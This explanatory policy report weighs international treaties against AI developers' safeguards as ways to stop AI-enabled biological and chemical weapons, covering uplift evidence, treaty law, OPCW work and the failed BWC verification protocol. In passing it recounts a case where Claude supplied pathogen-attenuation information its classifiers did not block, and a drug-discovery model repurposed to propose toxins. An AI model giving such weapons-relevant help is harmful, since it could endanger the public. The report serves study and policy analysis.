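# Treaties or Developer Safeguards: Two Routes to Preventing AI-Enabled Biological and Chemical Weapons

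## What are the two routes, and what does AI change?

Two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons in nearly every country. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, making or holding biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare relevant chemical plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The BWC has no inspectors. Both treaties are older than the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can answer expert questions about viruses and toxins, and governments disagree about how to keep those systems from helping anyone make a weapon.

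China favors strengthening the treaties and keeping the work inside the United Nations. The United States and its allies have relied on developer safeguards, which are measures taken by the companies that build the models. These companies test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and train it to refuse harmful requests. They also run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Finally, they check who holds each account and protect the model's files from theft.

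### Why biological and chemical weapons

In 1948, a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, recounts this history. Chemical weapons poison people, often within seconds or minutes, while biological weapons cause disease, which may take days or weeks to appear, according to *The New Danger*, a Fakti.bg news explainer from autumn 2026. Some pathogens also spread from person to person, so a small group could in principle do harm far out of proportion to the amount of material it made.

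Governments worry less about AI help with nuclear weapons because lack of knowledge is a smaller part of the obstacle to building them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear weapons take "significant infrastructure and resources to produce and maintain", and a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the materials and equipment for a biological weapon overlap with those of ordinary research. Commercial firms now sell made-to-order DNA that only specialised facilities could once produce. Expertise, which a language model can pass on, is therefore a larger part of the obstacle in biology.

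Developers and academics have given chemical risk less attention than biological risk in their evaluations, so most of the evidence on AI and weapons is about biology. In one chemical example, researchers took an AI model meant for drug discovery, reversed its aim, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Somebody would still have had to make and test them.

Governments worry as much about who might use AI's help as about what that help contains. Much of the concern is about non-state actors. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Security Council resolution forbids states to support such actors in seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to control the relevant goods through its own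 laws. Ken McCallum, who heads the British security service MI5, has warned that AI could increase the biological danger, particularly if the weapons reach non-state actors.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the means they would otherwise have, such as the internet. Alarming demonstrations often leave out this comparison. A February 2026 RAND commentary describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a container of test tubes into a White House office building in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration showed that a chatbot would provide the information, but not what a trained scientist and weapons inspector could have done without one.

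Uplift also varies by user. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information and troubleshooting advice but then to be limited by their own laboratory skills. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put the same advice into practice. Safeguards on the model matter less for laboratory insiders, who already have authorised access. States gain the least in relative terms because they start from a high base, but a modest gain for a state with specialists, private data and automated laboratories could matter more in absolute terms than a large gain for an amateur.

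### Two kinds of AI system

General-purpose models are chatbots and the "agents" that companies build from them, which carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software. They work mainly with text, and can explain, plan, summarise and troubleshoot. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, describes them in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) as tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. That description fits Evo, a model trained on genomes that writes new DNA, better than it fits her example, AlphaFold, which is best known for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

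One experiment shows most clearly how far the second kind has come. Researchers used Evo and its successor to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and laboratory tests found 16 that worked. Chan and colleagues call this a move from designing parts to designing viable biological systems, but note that no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that then worked in laboratory tests. A dangerous human virus would need many properties beyond those of a working phage, such as the ability to spread between people and to evade immunity.

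The two kinds are merging in use because agents can now operate biological tools on a user's behalf. Someone who could not run the specialist software may get results by typing a request, though nobody yet knows how much this helps a beginner. The difference between the kinds still matters for policy, because a few large companies run the leading chatbots while the biological tools are scattered. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 biological tools across 76 countries. Another, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found any safeguards on only 3% of 375 tools.

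Nearly everything in this field is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine designers and could help an attacker. Nathan Paxton, writing in September 2026 in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, calls biological tools a near-ideal example, since using a tool reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. He takes a case from the AI company Anthropic's threat report of the same month, the first in which the company documented misuse that could support weapons development. A user's research focused explicitly on attenuation, or weakening a pathogen, and Anthropic's model Claude supplied information that its classifiers did not block. Because vaccine makers also weaken pathogens, Anthropic had to judge the user's purpose from context, including their country, the credibility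 of their institution and whether they were hiding their identity or location.

### From intent to weapon

An attacker must first want a biological or chemical weapon, then learn how to make it, choose a design, obtain the materials, produce and test the agent, and release it. The table shows, in general terms, where each route can interrupt this sequence. An "open-weight" model in the table is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it without the developer's involvement.

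| Step | Where treaties act | Where developer safeguards act | Where neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Bans on state programmes; national laws against private ones under Resolution 1540 | Checks on accounts and patterns of use | Purposes that leave no trace in treaty reports or chat logs |
| Knowledge | Hardly at all: the bans fall on weapons, and most science stays open | Refusals, classifiers, account checks | Textbooks, the internet, open-weight models |
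| Design | The ban on developing weapons applies, but no inspector looks at computer work | Filters on general-purpose models; restricted access to a few biological tools | Most biological AI tools |
| Materials | CWC declarations and inspections; national controls under Resolution 1540 | Refusal of advice on obtaining them | DNA orders where no law requires makers to check them |
| Production and testing | CWC inspections; under the BWC a ban without inspections | Refusal of help with laboratory problems | Small biological laboratories |
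| Release | International investigation of alleged use, after the event | Refusal of help with planning | Outbreak detection and medical response, which fall to public health |

A claim that either route "works" is best read as a claim about one or more of these rows. Developer safeguards are strongest on knowledge and design, where AI has so far added the most. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift is real but "primarily affects digital rather than physical tasks". Treaties are more effective on the lower rows, where inspectors can examine chemicals, buildings and equipment. They are weak there for biological weapons, because the BWC bans production but includes no means of checking for it.

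Neither treaties nor developer safeguards provide most of the protection at the step between design and materials, when a machine turns a DNA sequence on a computer into a molecule. The sequence is harmless until then, and the firms that make DNA can check what customers order and who they are, a practice known as synthesis screening. AI makes this screening harder, since many checks compare orders with known dangerous sequences and AI can produce designs that resemble them less. Governments have also begun to act at this step. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a *Science* report on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

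A state differs most from a lone attacker in intent, the first row. Paxton argues that a state's wish for a biological weapon comes from its pursuit of security or prestige, long before any laboratory work, and changes as the state's goals change. He also suggests that the AI race itself could shift intent. If American leaders talk of gaining an overwhelming lead and locking China out, Beijing may assume the worst about what Washington would do with that lead. Chatbot filters can't address that problem. Treaties at least give rivals a place to raise it, though that falls far short of solving it.

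### How large is the risk?

The most authoritative attempt at an answer is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report contains no policy recommendations, so neither side can claim it as support for its route.

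Bengio and colleagues are fairly confident that general-purpose AI systems can supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons and help users overcome technical obstacles. On many tests of relevant knowledge, these systems match or exceed experts. In the best-known result, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The raw scores suggest less mastery than that ranking does. Chan and colleagues report that the model scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1% on questions within the virologists' own fields. The questions were hard for everyone, and answering them is not the same as doing the laboratory work.

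Bengio and colleagues find "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the danger, and their chapter on biological and chemical risks gives no numerical estimate of the chance of an attack. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI called its step precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not definitively found that its model had reached this threshold, but could not rule out that more testing would show it had. Such decisions are weak evidence of danger because they reflect the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models.

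Some of the uncertainty will be hard to remove. A direct experiment would have one group try to make a weapon with AI and another without, but this would be dangerous and might break the treaties it was meant to serve. Researchers instead use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and often withhold details of their findings. Information about state programmes is usually secret. Evaluators also tend to test one system at a time, whereas a real attacker might combine several. Bengio and colleagues cannot tell whether the results overstate or understate the risk. Earlier, the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had called the evidence base "limited and contested" and found that the help AI gives varies between stages of weapons development.

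Some experts hold that equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill still stop most novices, while others think AI has already made the task somewhat easier than the internet alone did. They also disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up people who already have training or brings in people who have none, which matters because the second group is far larger. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence from before December 2025. Later trials, reviewed by Chan and colleagues, show much larger gains on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work, and incidents reported by Anthropic show that some people bring worrying projects to chatbots. Neither the trials nor the incidents establish how many people could finish such a project.

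### The disagreement

Because the size of the risk is unclear, each side can argue that its own approach is the prudent one. China's State Council Information Office (2025), in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, calls for a legally binding addition to the BWC with "an effective verification mechanism", supports a dedicated international agency for biological arms control, and rejects attempts to replace the UN as the forum. It also names the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as a growing concern. Supporters of this route can argue that a treaty binds states regardless of which company's model an attacker uses, if any, and that every member has a say in it. The argument for relying on developers is that a company can block a dangerous request as it arrives and adjust its filters within weeks, while negotiators have spent decades on BWC verification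 without reaching agreement. Both routes have gaps, since a treaty binds only the states that consent to it and non-state actors never sign, while a company controls only its own models and most of its commitments are voluntary.

Western opinion on the treaty route ranges from interest to scorn. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, assumes that states should strengthen the Convention and argues that the new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as older ones.

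Neither camp is uniform. European governments have long wanted verification for the BWC, and several of them are closer to Beijing's stated position on it than to Washington's. Chinese laboratories also test their models for dangerous abilities and restrict what the models will answer. China supports voluntary measures as well as binding law. The State Council Information Office lists the voluntary Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 among China's contributions to biosecurity. Chinese researchers and foreign colleagues developed the guidelines, which set out ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct.

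## What do the treaties already require, and do they cover AI?

The main binding laws are the BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540, with voluntary principles such as the Tianjin Guidelines supplementing them. None of the three laws mentions AI. Both treaties ban weapons based on what their makers intend, whatever tools they use, so a weapon designed with a chatbot is as illegal as one designed from a textbook. The law is less clear about the stages before a weapon exists. It is also less clear about companies and individuals, because only states can join the treaties.

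### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the BWC, members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. The article has no list of forbidden germs, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium, but a government that grows far more of it than any vaccine or test needs is in breach. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

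Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office. These are the article's most important words for AI, because they mean it applies to a virus that a model designed and that never existed in nature as soon as someone makes it without a peaceful reason. At their review conferences, held roughly every five years, members have confirmed that the article applies to all relevant scientific developments.

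Article I bans developing weapons but does not mention research, and the Convention does not define where research ends and development begins. Much of what AI can contribute could count as either. A genetic sequence on a screen is not an agent or a toxin, so a state that had only made designs on a computer could claim that it had not yet developed anything. Other members could reply that development starts with designing a weapon in order to build it. The members have never agreed on an answer.

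Mely Caballero-Anthony, a professor of international relations in Singapore, argues more broadly in UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025) that the Convention does not comprehensively address synthetic biology or dual-use research, and that it risks becoming ineffective without specific guidelines. She is right that the detail is missing, but the ban still covers any weapon the new methods produce.

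Article III restricts helping others in two ways. The first prohibition bars members from transferring the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes a terrorist group, but it covers only agents, toxins, weapons and equipment. The second bars members from assisting others "in any way" to acquire those items, which would include giving advice, but it covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, neither prohibition covers a government that lets its own chatbot coach a private group. Review conferences have tried to close this gap by agreeing that Article III covers recipients at every level, including those below the state, but lawyers can still dispute how far such an understanding changes the words of the treaty.

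Article IV is the main provision covering private conduct. It requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its control. A state must therefore address the conduct of laboratories, companies and individuals, but it can choose the measures. The article provides no model law, sets no deadline and does not expressly require criminal penalties.

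A member that suspects another of cheating can invoke Article V, which commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then open an investigation. In 2022 Russia used both articles, alleging that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were violating the treaty. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint based on interviews with BWC delegations and other experts, this was the second use of Article V and the first of Article VI. The Council rejected Russia's draft resolution. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so a complaint about AI-assisted work in one of their countries would probably not lead to one.

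Article X, by contrast, gives members a right to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and requires them to apply the Convention without hampering one another's development. Many developing countries take this as a promise of technology and training. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela in particular accuse the United States of breaking that promise with sanctions and embargoes. Accused governments reply that they cooperate extensively and do not block legitimate transfers. *BWC Article X* traces the dispute to the treaty's failure to define what the article requires or how to judge compliance.

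The dispute bears directly on AI, because one side would see a rule that kept powerful biological tools from some countries as prudent, while the other would see it as discriminatory. It also holds up other business. In December 2024 the chair of the BWC Working Group, which members set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention, proposed first settling two mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X and one for reviewing science and technology. The review mechanism would have given members a permanent forum for assessing developments such as AI. The plan seemed to have broad support but did not achieve consensus.

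### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC's ban is more complete. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. They also promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes private people, and "in any way" includes advice, so the CWC has no gap like the one in BWC Article III. A government that knowingly let its own AI model advise a poisoner would be in breach.

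The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient used to make one), counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must report and what inspectors visit. The ban covers chemicals that aren't on these lists as well. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities.

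If an AI model proposed a previously undescribed toxic molecule and someone made it as a weapon, the Chemical Weapons Convention would require that person's state to treat any amount of it as a chemical weapon. But the molecule would not be on the treaty's schedules, so no member would have to declare it by name. The treaty partly addresses this by requiring members to declare large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, though a small workshop would fall well below the threshold.

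Members make these declarations yearly, and OPCW staff check a selection of the declared plants in routine inspections under Article VI, which governs civilian industry. A member with a specific suspicion can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although it can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The BWC has nothing comparable, because negotiations on a verification protocol failed in 2001.

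Under Article VII, each member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything that the treaty forbids a state to do, and must apply that law to its own citizens abroad. Helping someone make a chemical weapon should therefore already be an offence in every member state that has passed the required legislation.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the treaties. Its first paragraph bans states from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The second requires laws against private individuals and groups who make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons, and against anyone who attempts, assists or finances such acts or takes part as an accomplice. The third requires states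 to control "related materials" by keeping account of them, protecting them physically, and policing borders and exports.

A footnote to the resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could serve to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. They must also be covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or appear on a national control list. Technology can include know-how, so the definition could extend to some of the knowledge an AI model contains, or to the model itself, depending largely on what each government has listed. Later Council resolutions have urged states to control "intangible" transfers of technology, such as electronic ones, and to take account of rapid scientific advances, but these are requests and do not set a common standard for AI.

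A committee of all 15 Council members oversees the resolution. It collects national reports, records what laws each state has, and matches states that need help with those offering it. It does not investigate violations or impose sanctions. In November 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and ordered two comprehensive reviews, one after five years and one before the mandate ends. The five-year review is due in late 2027, the same year as the BWC's Tenth Review Conference.

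### Four test cases

If a state laboratory uses a foreign company's chatbot for weapons work, its government breaches the BWC or the CWC once the work amounts to development. Under the CWC, military preparations are also enough for a breach. Using a chatbot changes neither rule. Resolution 1540's rules on private weapons-makers do not apply to a state laboratory.

It is less clear whether the chatbot company's home government would be in breach. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, for instance when the company exercises governmental powers or acts under the state's direction or control. If a laboratory hid its identity and fooled an American company, the United States would not be in breach of Article III. If Washington knew and let the service continue, other states could call that assistance, and Washington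 could answer that tolerating a private sale is not assistance. Article IV would not clearly settle the argument, because it requires states to prevent weapons activity on their own territory or under their control, and this activity would be abroad.

If a company's model helps someone without government backing work towards a weapon, that person breaks national law wherever the state has carried out its duties under the treaties and Resolution 1540. The company breaches no treaty because it is party to none. It might have broken a national law against assisting, but such laws generally require that the helper knew of the crime or intended to further it, and with an automated service, perhaps no employee read the exchange. Neither the treaties nor the resolution requires a developer to test its models, refuse requests or check who its users are.

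The company's home state has a good defence against a claim that it breached the BWC if it has the required laws and enforces them, since Article IV leaves the choice of measures to each government. A critic would point to the word "prevent", because a government that has strong evidence that chatbots can help novices, and requires nothing of the companies, has arguably not taken "any necessary measures". This argument is the most promising basis in the existing BWC text for a duty to regulate developers, but no case or agreed interpretation has confirmed it. If the stranger is abroad, export law may also apply, because sending controlled technology across a border usually needs a licence. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which exporting governments agree common control lists, exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Chatbots draw heavily on published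 material, but nobody has settled whether an answer that assembles scattered public facts into advice for one user still counts as public.

Under these texts, publishing a biological AI tool is lawful almost everywhere. The tool is not an agent or a toxin, and if its makers built it for medicine or basic science, it is not equipment "designed to use" them for hostile purposes. A government that published a tool in order to help another state's weapons programme would breach Article III, but ordinary publishers have no such aim. Article X favours sharing, and the CWC has a similar provision for peaceful chemistry. Resolution 1540 would matter only if a state had put this kind of technology on its control list, and even then exemptions for published information could remove much of the effect. The law therefore covers what a user later does with the tool but leaves the decision to release it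 to national governments and the developer. A government that restricted release would have to defend the restriction against complaints under Article X.

The last case is a lone person who tries to make a weapon and fails. Resolution 1540 covers this most explicitly, since it requires states to outlaw attempts. Under the CWC, even a small amount of a toxic chemical is a weapon if its owner means to poison someone with it, so failing to finish the work would not excuse them. The BWC has no provision on attempts, and a state could meet Article IV in different ways. A state does not breach the treaties simply because someone on its territory tried to make a weapon, but it breaches Resolution 1540 if it has no law against trying. The 1540 committee could do little more than record the omission and offer help.

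National law decides what counts as an attempt, and criminal codes differ on this. Someone who has bought equipment and begun work is in a very different legal position from someone who has only asked a chatbot questions. In the second case, the AI company's logs may be the only evidence of an attempt, and no treaty obliges the company to search them or tell the police what it finds.

### What the OPCW has done about AI

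Of the three instruments, only the CWC has an organisation with its own inspectors and scientific advisers, the OPCW, which has had both work on AI. In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The OPCW then appointed a temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 countries, which worked through 2025. The European Union and the United States paid for the group, and China hosted one of its three meetings, in Shanghai.

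The group's conclusions appeared in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). The group found that AI tools can now help users plan how to make a chemical, which reduces the time and expertise that planning takes. Some vendors offer these tools with little or no checking of who the user is. The group reviewed published research and heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts. It ran no trials to measure the effect, so its findings are informed judgement and give little indication of how much an amateur would gain.

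The experts paid particular attention to automated laboratories. In a "cloud laboratory", customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments at the provider's site. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organisations running such services. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. Most of these are still in advanced research settings. If they spread, the group expects that they could change the signs inspectors use to recognise suspicious activity, since fewer skilled people would need to be present.

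Most of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. They include hiring data scientists, training inspectors with simulations, and using AI to process declarations and find inconsistencies in them, with human experts checking its work. The group also wants the OPCW to use AI to explore possible routes to known chemical warfare agents, so that it can prepare for them. The CWC permits work for protective purposes, though the results would themselves be sensitive.

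Only a few recommendations deal with AI companies, and these rely on persuasion. The group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of firms selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn them about weapons risks and encourage them to govern their products. It also wants the OPCW to draw up indicators of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries. Governments would often need the companies' cooperation to see these patterns, because the queries pass through the companies' systems. The group says the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", but suggests that it could contribute to certification standards. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a slide presentation of the results by the secretary of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and the group's vice-chair, describes the work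 as purely scientific and technical. Political decisions rest with the Director-General and the member states.

Those states had already given emerging technologies a separate agenda item at their annual conference in November 2025, where the Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) described AI as having a dual nature. The Russian news agency TASS reported that the agenda for the next conference, held in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026, included the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council and peaceful uses of chemistry.

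Britain raised AI in general terms in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It warned that AI could change "the nature and prevalence of the threat" but could also help with verification. It asked members to use the time before the CWC's 2028 Review Conference to make sure that the inspection system and the OPCW's expertise keep pace, and called for "substantial reform" of verification at that conference.

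Britain welcomed more conventional measures. The Executive Council had unanimously backed a revised 2027 budget, which provides for a return to 241 Article VI inspections, and a decision to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse biological toxins. In October, Britain had told the Council in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* that a network of toxin laboratories would help identify such poisons and who had used them. Both measures could help against a weapon made with AI, but neither requires anything of the companies that build AI models.

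China devoted its side event to an older grievance, the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned on Chinese soil in the Second World War. According to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended. The Chinese delegation told them that Japan had missed four deadlines for destroying the weapons and risked missing a fifth in 2027.

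## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification system?

The OPCW sends inspectors to chemical plants every year, but no organisation does the same for vaccine factories or germ laboratories. The governments that wrote the BWC left inspections out. Member states later spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, but gave up in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. AI has revived this dispute, because anyone who wants a treaty to control AI-assisted weapons has to explain how members would know if a state was cheating.

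### A ban without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more and were less willing to give up. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both. It had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. Western governments did not insist on inspections, because they doubted that inspectors could find a small biological programme. They also thought biological weapons had so little military value next to nuclear ones that a state would gain little from cheating, so the lack of inspections hardly mattered.

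The Soviet Union soon proved this wrong by building the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the treaty, much of it behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other treaty members had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged the military cause in 1992. Iraq also made biological weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far wider powers than any arms control treaty provides, but it still took them until 1995 to get the government to admit to an offensive programme.

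As a first, milder step, members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In most years since, fewer than half the members have submitted one, and nobody is responsible for checking the reports.

### What the experts found

Members disagreed at their review conference in September 1991 about whether anyone could verify the treaty, so they asked government experts to study the question from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. VEREX (1993) identified 21 potential measures. Some would take place on site, such as staff interviews, records audits and sampling. Others would work from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications. The experts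 judged each measure against six criteria, including how well it could separate banned work from permitted work and how it would affect commercial confidentiality.

They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that several together could increase confidence that members were keeping their promises. An inspector who finds a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, learns little, because vaccine makers use the same equipment. If the government has already declared what the plant makes, the inspector can compare the size of the tank, the purchase records and the staff's accounts with that declaration. A mismatch doesn't prove there is a weapon, but it gives other members a specific question to ask.

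Supporters of verification took this finding as grounds to go ahead, while sceptics pointed out that the experts had not promised that the measures would catch a determined cheat. When a BWC Special Conference considered the study in 1994, delegates accepted that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention and noted that sensitive commercial information needed protection.

The conference then created the Ad Hoc Group, which was open to all members. Its mandate was to consider measures "including possible verification measures" and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The measures had to be reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as unintrusive as possible. Developing countries also secured a place for peaceful cooperation under Article X. Inspections and access to technology were now part of one negotiation, so a delegation could hold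 up either to win concessions on the other.

### The chairman's text

The talks ran from 1995 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and delegates took charge of particular subjects. In 1996, an Iranian official led the work on definitions and a British official led the work on compliance (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996). The draft grew long and filled with square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. In March 2001, Tóth offered his own text of about 200 pages, with a compromise on each open point. It had four main tools.

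Each year, members would have declared their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites, giving everyone a picture of normal activity in each country.

Staff of a new organisation would have made short visits to declared sites picked at random, mainly to check that the declarations were accurate. The host would have received advance notice and decided how much the visitors could see. Governments could also have invited visits to get technical help or clear up a doubt.

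A member with serious suspicions could have asked for an investigation of a suspected attack or of a particular facility, including an undeclared one. A majority of the organisation's executive council would have had to approve a facility investigation, whereas challenge inspections under the CWC need no vote to go ahead.

The last tool was a standing organisation modelled on the OPCW, with a conference of members, an executive council and a technical staff.

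### The American rejection

When delegates met in July 2001 to decide on the text, most were ready to accept it as the basis for a deal. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, count statements of support on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part in the talks. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegates on 25 July that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The United States objected to the whole approach rather than to particular clauses.

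Mahley's main argument, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the protocol would miss cheats and "not improve our ability to verify compliance". A government with a secret programme would not declare it, and a small laboratory could clean up before a visit. Most visits would fall on honest countries, and a clean result might give a dishonest one undeserved credit. Supporters answered that they had never promised certainty, but that the protocol would have made a cheat do two things it otherwise didn't have to do: keep a false declaration consistent year after year and risk an investigation of an undeclared site.

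The United States also feared that declarations and visits might show an enemy which diseases its troops were protected against and where the gaps were. Supporters of these measures replied that the host would control access during a visit and that members already reported on biodefence under the voluntary system. The worry became easier to understand that September, when the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including the building of a model Soviet germ bomblet, that officials described as defensive. But critics argued that secret work of this kind makes other countries suspect a weapons programme, and that openness would have helped the United States.

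The third objection concerned trade secrets. Visitors to a drug plant might learn which microbe strains a company used or how it ran its production, and competitors could profit from that knowledge. American drug companies lobbied hard against routine visits, though they could accept investigations of serious suspicions with strong protections. Industry groups in Europe and Japan had similar concerns. Supporters pointed to the CWC, under which inspectors had been visiting chemical plants since 1997 with rules to protect confidential information. Several governments had also run practice visits to biological sites and found ways to protect sensitive details. The comparison with chemical plants is imperfect, since a biotechnology firm's most valuable asset may be a living strain that fits in a small tube, but Tóth's text gave visitors no right to take strains.

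Finally, American officials worried about export controls. Some developing countries saw the protocol as a chance to end the Australia Group's common controls, arguing that a state that had accepted inspections was entitled to buy the controlled goods. Tóth's text left national controls in place but gave members ways to raise complaints about refused exports, and American officials expected this to put steady pressure on the system of controls. European governments, most of which belonged to the Australia Group, thought the text protected that system well enough.

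The objections conflict, because a protocol strict enough to catch more cheats would have exposed more biodefence work and company secrets, and one lenient enough for drug companies would have caught fewer cheats. Critics of the American decision complained that negotiators had weakened the text partly to satisfy Washington, which then rejected it as too weak. A defender of the decision could answer that the conflict is inherent in biology, and that no level of intrusion would have satisfied both concerns. Neither argument settles whether a modest protocol would have been better than none. James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the BWC, thought it would have been. He had told a congressional hearing two weeks earlier that "our security [would be] enhanced by the completion of the protocol", according to the account published with Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons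 Convention*.

### Who else resisted

The United States took most of the blame for the protocol's failure, but other governments also had reservations. The European Union was the protocol's strongest supporter, and Britain did much of the drafting on compliance. European governments were willing to accept weaker visits than they wanted, but not to go ahead without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme.

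Russia pressed for agreed lists of dangerous agents and for limits on the quantities a state could hold. Other delegations feared that a limit would make any smaller quantity look legal, even though legality under Article I depends on why a state holds an agent. Russia's past conduct also affected the talks. Under a 1992 agreement with Britain and the United States, it had let foreign experts visit some civilian sites, but it never opened its military biological facilities to them.

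Iran was among the strongest opponents of the Australia Group and wanted the protocol to guarantee access to technology. It now calls a binding instrument "indispensable" and, in a statement published by its Foreign Ministry, accuses the United States of having blocked one in 2001. Iran does not mention in the statement that its own demands on exports had made the negotiation difficult.

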